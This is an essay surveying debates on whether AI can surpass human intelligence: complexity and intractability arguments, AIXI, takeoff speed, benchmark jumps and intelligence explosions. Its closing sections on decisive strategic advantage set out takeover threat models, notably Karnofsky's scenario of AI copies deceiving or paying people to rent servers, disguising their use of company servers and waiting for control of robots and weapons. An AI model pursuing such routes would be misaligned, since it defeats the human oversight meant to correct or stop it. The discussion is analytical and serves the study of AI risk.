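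Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could try to build machines that exploit the same quantum processes. There is also little reason to think such processes exist. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, explains that a quantum computer can simulate any system that obeys quantum mechanics, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If so, an ordinary computer could eventually calculate anything that a brain, or anything else in nature, can. This claim, which physicists call the physical Church–Turing thesis, can't be proved but fits everything they know.

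The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is relevant to this debate because it is written in Lean, a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies. It suggests that the sentences machines can't prove limit them less than Lucas and Penrose's argument implied, since the most famous open problem in mathematics was not one of those sentences. The proof doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose, who never denied that machines can find proofs where proofs exist.

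### Complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argues that nobody will ever build a machine with general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith think human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings, whose countless parts interact in ways that keep changing. They argue that nobody can write a mathematical model that predicts such a system well enough to reproduce it, and that engineers can build software only from mathematical models.

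However, a machine could do what the human system does without reproducing it, just as an aircraft flies without reproducing a bird. Evolution produced intelligence without a model of it, and the engineers who train language models don't start with a theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to past examples, and that complex systems keep producing situations unlike past ones. This is a difficulty for machines, but people also learn from the past and often handle new situations badly, so a machine only has to handle them better than we do to surpass us.

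Language models can now hold ordinary conversations on almost any subject, which counts against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will not master human language. AI's results in mathematics count for less, because mathematics has fixed rules and they never doubted that computers could do well in such domains. A better test would be whether AI can work for months among people with conflicting aims and unwritten rules, and there is still little evidence on that. Genewein and colleagues accept that even a superintelligence might be unable to simulate economies or societies precisely, but that limit applies to humans too.

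### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise an apparently more rigorous objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but argue that reproducing it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the required resources become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity.

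Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Dr Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, and the resulting program has to pick human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance. They prove that even this is intractable by showing that a fast method would also solve a problem that computer scientists already believe to be intractable. In that problem, you receive examples labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you have to find out which. With a fast method, you could give it the examples, test the program it produced on new ones and see whether it beat chance. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy"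 of a human mind.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the gap in this proof. The task is supposed to involve data about human behaviour, but the proof allows any data that a fast program could generate. Some such data is impossible to learn from in practice, such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is equally hard to learn. The same reasoning would show that machines can't learn to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a suitable learning method might exploit. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

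Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning can produce human-like AI, but his later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), adds an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced human minds, then either the task was tractable or an exponentially unlikely accident happened here. Worst cases can also be a poor guide to practice. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI already provides most of the benefits people would expect if every problem with easily checked answers were also easy to solve, even though codes remain secure.

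The theorem is about imitating people, so it would not rule out superintelligence even if Guerzhoy were wrong. The best chess programs make moves that no human would consider, which is partly why they win. The second species argument requires a machine that reaches its goals, whether or not it behaves like a human.

Later results partly support both sides. As van Rooij and colleagues predicted, careful testing has revealed large differences between AI and humans. For example, the models that solved hard problems miscounted coffee mugs. But "decoy" poorly describes a system that gets 49 out of 50 unpublished physics calculations right.

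In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues still holds, because it does not depend on that hypothesis. But the time needed can grow fast enough to make a problem intractable and still grow much more slowly than an exponential, so there is now less reason to think it would be astronomical.

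### AIXI and the theoretical limit

Nothing in principle seems to stop machines at the human level, but they must reach a limit somewhere. According to Fox, no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute something that no computer can. Other problems are solvable but quickly become impractical as they grow. If each extra item on a list doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

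Hutter's theory of AIXI describes the best possible agent under the Legg-Hutter score, the weighted average of performance across all computable environments. AIXI starts with every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, and assigns higher probability to shorter programs. Suppose it sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. One short program continues the pattern forever, while a longer one continues it to the hundredth digit and then prints only zeros. AIXI keeps both as hypotheses but gives the shorter one a much higher probability. It discards any program that makes a wrong prediction.

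To choose an action, AIXI considers every plan it could follow and calculates how much reward the plan would bring if each remaining program were true. It averages these rewards, giving more weight to more likely programs, and takes the first step of the best plan. It explores unfamiliar things when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later, and stops when it isn't. No other agent does better on average, though some may do better in a particular world.

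No computer can run AIXI, however fast, because AIXI would need to know which programs run forever without producing a prediction, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, built a much reduced version that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man by trial and error. Such approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need enormous increases for small gains. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. Researchers have proposed extensions that address this.

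AIXI's score is a ceiling, and Hutter asks how far below it humans are. In a world of only tic-tac-toe, an attentive adult would already be at the ceiling, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible game to its end, but no computer we could build in practice could do this, so players can keep improving without ever reaching the top. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he can't rule it out. He also warns that small differences near the top could matter a lot, as in a sprint, where a fraction of a second can decide who wins.

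People had played chess for well over a thousand years before computers beat them, and the best programs now defeat the best humans almost every time, so human players were clearly a long way from the ceiling. AI's recent proofs suggest the same about mathematics. There may be less room to improve on humans in politics or war, where much depends on things that nobody can find out in time. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AIs working together. They believe present methods might lead to superintelligence, but say the theoretical case for this is incomplete and inconclusive.

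### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, agrees that people can build AGI but denies that it could be superior to us in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes humans as "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. He thinks that believing some facts will always be beyond human understanding is much like believing in magic. Part of his reasoning is that any general-purpose computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pen and unlimited paper can also carry out any computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, everything an artificial mind does is a computation, so a person could in principle work through the same steps. The machine might be faster and have more memory,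 but people can use computers to make up for that.

Deutsch's claim about what people can understand in principle, even if true, does not refute the second species argument, because understanding could take them too long. A language model with 100 billion weights does around 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years. In a conflict, people who understood a rival's plan only centuries later would be no better off than if they could never understand it. Computers could help them keep up only if the computers were about as capable as the rival's and people could trust them.

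Carrying out steps is also different from understanding them. After 6,000 years of arithmetic, the person would have the model's next word but no idea why it was a good one. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Being able to carry out any computation doesn't guarantee that people can understand everything, so Deutsch needs another reason to think they can explain everything.

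His best reason is that people keep finding ways around their limits. We can hold only about four separate things in mind at once, but we invent concepts that pack many things into one. A pilot can think about "lift" without following billions of air molecules. Reading the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would take someone about 24 years, at ten seconds a line and 2,000 working hours a year. But mathematicians may find a few ideas that make most of those lines unnecessary, as they have with other long proofs.

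Some concepts might resist this kind of packing. No dog will ever understand prime numbers, however long it has, and some ideas could be equally out of our reach. Deutsch would reply that people can create explanations and dogs can't. We would struggle to recognise an idea beyond our reach, but we can test whether people can learn concepts that machines discovered first. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions that involved these concepts. This supports Deutsch, but Schut's team had first selected concepts that another program could learn from a few examples, so they did not test the ones hardest to teach.

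## Is general intelligence a threshold or a point on a slope?

If Deutsch is right that people can create explanations and chimpanzees can't, human ancestors must have crossed a threshold in ability within the last few million years. Machines may still have a similar threshold to cross. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they do, while other researchers think ability mostly increases gradually and that the human case is a poor guide to AI.

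### Chimpanzees and the Moon

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's (Wnuk, 2015, *Brain Evolution*) and has much the same parts. The two species' achievements differ by far more than a factor of three, since chimpanzees have never made a wheel, let alone flown to the Moon as humans have. Somewhere between the chimpanzee brain and the human one, a fairly small change seems to have produced an enormous change in ability.

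Yudkowsky and Soares add, on If Anyone Builds It, that if ability rose evenly from chimpanzees to humans, we might expect chimpanzee scientists whose results were often wrong, but chimpanzees don't write at all. Nor has anyone found signs that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, was making poor attempts to build nuclear reactors two million years ago. To them, the change looks sudden, as if a dam broke.

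In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use an example to suggest how a modest change in learning could have such wide effects. Alice learns her way around a new town by memorising each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but a town with 20 places worth visiting has 190 possible trips between two of them, and Beth can make every one. Yudkowsky and Soares think human learning is more like Beth's, though they say that generality comes in degrees. For example, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess, couldn't even play checkers, while the methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of generality, so nobody can say where on this scale a threshold lies.

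The human brain is also more than a chimpanzee brain scaled up by a factor of three. Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* reports that the areas involved in language and cognition have enlarged greatly over evolutionary time, so the change in the parts that matter most may have been large.

*Homo erectus* never developed modern technology, but it made stone hand axes that no chimpanzee has equalled. Every species between chimpanzees and ourselves is extinct, so a gradual rise in intelligence would look like a sudden jump. Modern humans also spent most of their history using stone tools. If cumulative culture took them to the Moon, the threshold may have been the point at which groups began to gain knowledge faster than they lost it. That would fit the comparison with nuclear fission quite well, but the threshold would lie as much in how people learn from each other as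 in any one person's brain.

### What evolution selected for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply to the chimpanzee argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees' survival hardly depends on designing technology or doing science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When the ancestors of humans began to live in ways that rewarded such abilities, evolution started to favour them, and they improved quickly. Selection for culture was also weak because evolution acts mainly on individuals, and an individual who passes on a discovery gains little from doing so, even though culture helps whole groups enormously.

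AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last. If a simple change would make models far more useful, somebody has probably tried it already. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, although abilities that nobody is aiming for may still improve suddenly.

Some people make a different version of the chimpanzee argument, in which evolution is a slow process that produced a much faster one, human learning, so training might likewise produce something inside a model that gains abilities faster than training can add them. Pope rejects this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One weakness in the comparison is that human ancestors had a great deal to gain once they could teach their children, because genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Developers already train each model on what millions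 of people have learned and written down, so AI has had much of that gain from the start.

Ngo, who gave the second species argument its name, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but far from convincing. He considered three reasons why other animals never developed an advanced culture, and guessed at how likely each was to be the main one:

- Culture isn't very useful to a species until its general and social skills are close to human level (40 percent).
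- Culture would have been useful, but evolution did not select for it directly (45 percent).
- The skills that culture requires are too complex for such species to acquire (15 percent).

Only the second of these supports Christiano. If the first is right, even a breeder who wanted clever chimpanzees would see little progress for a long time and then a lot at once. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will pass through a chain of about ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent the chain is about twenty people long, and at 99 percent about a hundred. A reader replied that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can keep may still grow gradually as copying improves.

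Ngo also doubts that developers will find every simple improvement promptly. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models, for years after an influential book criticised them in 1969. He suspects that if nobody had ever seen an animal with culture, nobody would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers also can't always specify the abilities they want, so they may train models on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the results carry over. If they overlook an idea while computing power keeps growing, finding it later could bring a bigger jump than finding it earlier would have.

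Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. In his hypothetical example, someone who has spent years on physics learns abstract algebra unusually fast. Their ability in algebra seems to jump only because they had been trying to learn something else. Shah thinks developers don't need to be cleverer than evolution for progress to be smooth, as long as they keep judging their systems by usefulness.

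Christiano and Shah make the stronger case about what the chimpanzee comparison can prove. We know of only one case in which something like general intelligence appeared, and the process that produced it wasn't selecting for it, so we can infer little from it about what will happen when engineers aim for general intelligence. But Ngo's point about what developers overlook doesn't depend on chimpanzees, and it means surprises are still possible. He also warns against overstating the dispute, since even the "slow" version that Christiano expects would be much faster than most people forecast.

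### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the history of other inventions. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have brought the same improvement. Chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. AI Impacts had verified only about five single advances in any technology that were worth more than ten years, and knew of several other likely ones. It found no convincing reason to think AGI would be an exception.

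People often cite copying as a reason to expect a threshold. Once a company has trained one AGI, it can run a million copies, which seems like a jump in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a week, but most of them already have one that is almost as good. Copying only enlarges whatever jump the new software already makes over the old.

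Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related objection in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He thinks many of the classic arguments about AI risk rely on a "brain in a box" scenario, in which narrow AI tools barely change the world until, within a month or even a day, someone has a single system with roughly human abilities in everything. Garfinkel thinks it more likely that AI systems will take over more tasks each year and that individual systems will gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and many other very capable systems would already exist. He put the chance of a jump as large as the one in the "brain in a box" scenario below 10 percent, though he called the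 number somewhat made up.

Garfinkel understands the appeal of the chimpanzee argument. If human evolution had taken a century, nothing remarkable might have happened until the last year or even the last month, when a species that could barely make tools suddenly went to the Moon. He says he would take a sudden jump more seriously if someone could show which events in human evolution correspond to which steps in AI development, but nobody has yet done this convincingly.

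Garfinkel's forecast has held up well so far. AI changed programming and mathematics before any system could do everything a person can, and the best models solve problems that mathematicians can't but still miscount coffee mugs. However, gradual change can still be very fast. He distinguishes the pace of change from how abruptly that pace increases, and for people to have some warning, the pace would only need to increase smoothly.

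### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

On one well-known test, AI seems to have done just what Garfinkel doubted. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of video games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few controls, but no instructions, and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent.

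OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent in September (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100 percent with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

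ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on this test beside scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples. Seven models from October and November show the pattern.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
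| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

From the first model to the fourth, scores rise 24 points on the older test and hardly at all on the newer one. From the fourth to the fifth, they rise ten points on the older test and 95 on the newer one. A person who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that AI had crossed a threshold.

Much of this comes from how the foundation calculates the scores. For each level of a game, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. It also stops the AI once it has used about five times as many actions as people typically need. Suppose people need 10 actions to finish a level, the first model needs 60, and each new model needs 10 fewer than the one before. The first model is stopped before it finishes and scores nothing. The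 next five score 4, 6, 11, 25 and 100 percent. Each model improves on the previous one by the same number of actions, but the last improvement accounts for three-quarters of the total rise in score.

The levels have a similar effect. A player has to finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An AI with a 50 percent chance of finishing each level it reaches, as efficiently as a person, would score about 12 percent on average. With an 80 percent chance, it would average about 46 percent.

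The improvement is real, though this arithmetic exaggerates it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The March models could hardly finish a level.

The software around a model can also produce a jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software that determines which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. According to The Decoder, the standard harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action. A harness that kept the reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with no change to the model's weights. A person exploring a maze would improve just as suddenly if given pencil and paper. Small additions like this might be AI's closest equivalent to the change that let human ancestors accumulate culture.

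Christiano predicts in his reply that an ability can improve rapidly when developers begin to aim for it, and a new test gives them a target. The foundation suspected that companies had trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. In one case, a Gemini model correctly matched numbers to colours in a puzzle although nobody had told it the code. If companies have since trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, part of the rise comes from that training, and we should expect less improvement in unfamiliar situations elsewhere.

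Broader measures have risen more evenly. Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A steady rise is compatible with sudden jumps on single tests. If scores on fifty tests each jump from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, but at different times over five years, their average will rise smoothly.

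A steadily rising index doesn't rule out a threshold, however. In a nuclear reactor, the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces can rise steadily from 0.98 to 1.01, but the chain reaction sustains itself only once that number reaches 1. We couldn't learn this from the rise alone. To find a similar threshold in AI, we would need to know what processes the ability affects.

Genewein and colleagues think that, if progress keeps accelerating, it is more apt to expect a series of transformative changes than the single great step people often imagine human-level AGI to be. These changes would come as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Some would come without any new ability. The mental work that today's best models can do might become so cheap and standardised that anyone could buy it from competing suppliers, which they call "cognitive industrialization".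 A company could then order a proof or a rewritten program the way it now orders steel. The earlier industrialization also took many decades and many inventions, and it would be hard to name the day on which the economy became industrial.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Self-improvement is the most likely place for a threshold like the reactor's, because more capable AI can do more to improve AI. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes I. J. Good's 1965 version of this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, which could do the same. He concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

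As with Chalmers's amplification, whether progress explodes depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find compared with the ability to find them. Economists often describe such a loop with an equation that Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

- A is some measure of the AI's ability, and dA/dt is how fast it is growing.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- r is the return to ability. If r is 1, an AI that is twice as able improves twice as fast. If r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

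The table compares three values of r, with A and k both starting at 1. One unit of time could stand for a year or a decade.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |

When r is 0.5, ability grows ever faster, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes about 0.7 units of time. When r is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. All the doublings fit into one unit, so ability passes every finite level before time 1, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. The equation would only need to describe reality well for part of the way up.

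In this model, r = 1 is a threshold much like the one in a reactor. Ord shows how r could exceed 1 even though good ideas get harder to find. A is how efficiently AI researchers use a fixed stock of computers, so doubling A doubles the number of researchers who can run at once. Twice as many researchers won't make twice as much progress, because they will duplicate some of each other's work. If they make 1.74 times as much progress and the remaining ideas are 1.41 times as hard to find, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 23 percent, so growth speeds up without limit and r is about 1.3. If the remaining ideas were twice as hard to find, the growth rate would fall instead. Ord points out that this loop would produce more researchers of the same quality, so it is really an explosion of labour. Researchers who also became more intelligent might do better.

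It would be very hard to tell from early measurements which side of the threshold AI is on. With r at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, ability at time 1 is 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9. Measures of AI ability are far too rough to distinguish these. But with r at 1.1, ability grows without limit as time approaches 10, while with the two lower values it stays finite at every time.

The shape of the curve depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess programs' ratings, called Elo scores, have risen roughly in a straight line. Every extra 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by odds. Some measures can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. The average time between an AI's mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, but the AI may only have become perfectly reliable at routine tasks. People who disagree about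 whether intelligence has a threshold may therefore agree about the facts but measure progress differently.

### Why each generation takes time

In the equation above, every small gain in ability immediately speeds up the next. But real improvements come in steps, because a person or an AI has to have an idea, test it, train a new model and put it to use. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he shows that it matters more than how much each generation gains.

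If r = 2 again, but each generation lasts one unit of time and gains an amount equal to the square of its ability, ability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At time 1, when the smooth version would have become infinite, ability has only doubled. It stays finite at every later time too, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any rule of growth, as long as generations can't become shorter than some fixed minimum.

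A vertical asymptote therefore requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero, fast enough that the total stays finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers running on computers take two years to double the computers' speed, the next doubling should take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if the generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote, however large the gain per generation.

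Ord thinks it very unlikely that generations can become arbitrarily short. Software that surrounds a model might take seconds to revise, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Quick revisions would soon stop yielding improvements if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work from people, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and finally level off as it approached some ceiling. On this view, automating research moves the world from one slope to a steeper one, though people living through the change might still call it a threshold.

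### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI has begun to contribute. Ord cites systems that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, which is most of what AI chips do, and others that write code for new models or run experiments to improve them. Genewein and colleagues add that AI has improved the circuits of chips already in production and helped to translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

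Leaders of AI companies often go further. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that several of them believe machines have begun to accelerate their own progress, and quotes DeepMind's Hassabis as saying that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity". But according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind's own figures from October showed no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

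It isn't surprising that so much automation brings so little acceleration. Suppose that writing code takes up a third of a research team's time. If AI does all of it instantly and everything else takes as long as before, the team works only 1.5 times as fast. Garfinkel likewise argued that science in general consists of many different tasks, so it is unlikely to go from human to automatic in a single year. But the speedup grows sharply as the last tasks are automated. A team that automates 90 percent of its work can go ten times as fast, and one that automates 99 percent can go a hundred times as fast. Here too, steady progress in the share of work that AI can do would look like a jump in speed.

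At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may not contradict the October report. Things could have changed in the weeks between, or AI's help may have kept progress at its old pace as new ideas became harder to find. The October report deserves more weight because it compares progress with a trend, while calling AI's help a major factor doesn't show how much slower progress would have been without it.

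AI Impacts gives a general reason for doubt: feedback loops are common, but they very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to take over. Garfinkel adds that for one AI system to improve itself faster than everyone else can improve theirs, it would already have to contribute more to AI research than all the others together. That would require an earlier jump. But a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry doesn't need such a head start, and the companies describe this kind of loop.

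Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, meaning how long it takes for one model's discoveries to make the next one better. Outsiders can't tell this from release dates, such as those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about eleven weeks apart.

An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to approach an asymptote to be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and a company three months behind its rival would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of research.

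## Does greater intelligence bring power?

A laboratory that did ten years' worth of research every year would soon know far more than its rivals, but it would have to turn that knowledge into money, machines or allies before it could dictate to anyone. Premise 4 of the second species argument, that greater ability brings greater power, depends on how easily a smarter party could do this while other people tried to stop it.

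### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. The term is Bostrom's, and in *Superintelligence* he uses it to mean a lead that allows "complete world domination." The holder could be one AI, many AIs acting together, or a government or company that controls an AI. Being stronger than everyone else isn't enough. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it had only about nine in mid-1946 and didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

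People who think machines could gain such a lead usually describe four routes to it:

- Technology: a smarter party could invent weapons that nobody else can make or resist. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.
- Persuasion: it could recruit people, deceive them, pay them or threaten them.
- Planning: it could choose plans that its opponents fail to foresee, and avoid any attempt they could detect and stop.
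- Numbers: it could run so many copies of itself that they outnumber the people opposing them.

Carlsmith similarly lists abilities that bring power: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. People already gain power through all of these, so the argument doesn't rely on a mysterious new force. But machines would have to be much better than people at some of them, unless their numbers alone were enough.

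### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy. If training takes 300 million times as much computing as running one copy for a year, whoever trained it can use the same computers to run 300 million copies for a year.

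Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI built around 2036. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer. He asks how worried we would be if an equally large population of skilled people on another planet tried to bring down civilisation over the internet.

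Karnofsky thinks switching off the computers would make things harder for the AIs but probably wouldn't stop them. They could pay or trick people into renting servers for them, or make a company's own servers appear to be doing normal work. They could also wait until people had put them in charge of enough robots and weapons. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to do any of this.

His estimate of the number of copies could be much too high. Today's best models use a lot of computation on each hard problem. If each copy needed a hundred times as much as he assumes, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million, which is still more than ten times Google's workforce.

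A bigger problem for Karnofsky's argument is that large populations often fail to overcome small ones. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons ruled nearly 300 million Indians, partly because Indians had no common organisation and many of them worked for the government or served in its army. The argument therefore depends more on coordination than on numbers. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, but they would also share weaknesses, so a way to stop one might stop them all.

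### Why the cleverest people seldom rule

In 1952 Israel's government offered Albert Einstein the presidency. He declined, saying he lacked both the natural aptitude and the experience to deal with people. People like Einstein mostly don't run the world, though we might expect them to if intelligence brought power.

Intelligence seems to help a little. In 2018 Renée Adams and colleagues used test results from Swedish military service to study men who later became chief executives. The median head of a large company had scored in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. But hardly any of the men who scored at least that well ever ran a large company.

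Defenders of the second species argument reply that humans differ little in intelligence. Their brains are similar, so factors such as ambition, charm, family and luck largely decide who gains power. Similarly, height helps in basketball even though the tallest professionals are seldom the best players. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is much larger, and no chimpanzee has overcome it through ambition or connections to gain power among humans.

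This is a good reply, but it works only if machines surpass people in the abilities that matter for power. Einstein was far better than other people at physics, but that was of little help in politics. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the AI takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with a model that can solve the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, but this gave Claude no power over anyone. We can't infer from a machine's mathematical ability alone how well it would do in politics or war.

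Ngo raised a related doubt about whether one modern human could take over the Stone Age world. You might know that germs cause disease and that iron comes from rock, but you would have to find the right rock, build a furnace and persuade strangers to feed you while you experimented. You could easily die of an infected cut first. A modern person's power comes mostly from other people's knowledge and work, as Franklin's crew found in the Arctic.

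Unlike the time traveller, an AI could run many copies of itself, and it would arrive in a world that already has factories, laboratories and delivery companies. Anyone with a bank account and an internet connection can order a furnace today. Ngo's comparison is therefore better evidence against the power of a lone genius without resources than against the power of a machine that people have connected to the economy.

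### Capability and power

In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. They think the word "intelligence" obscures the step from capability to power, which is the step that most needs defending. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced, and more and more jobs to consist of directing it. According to a podcast summary from the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor thinks that even a capable system can't wield real power without human and institutional choices.

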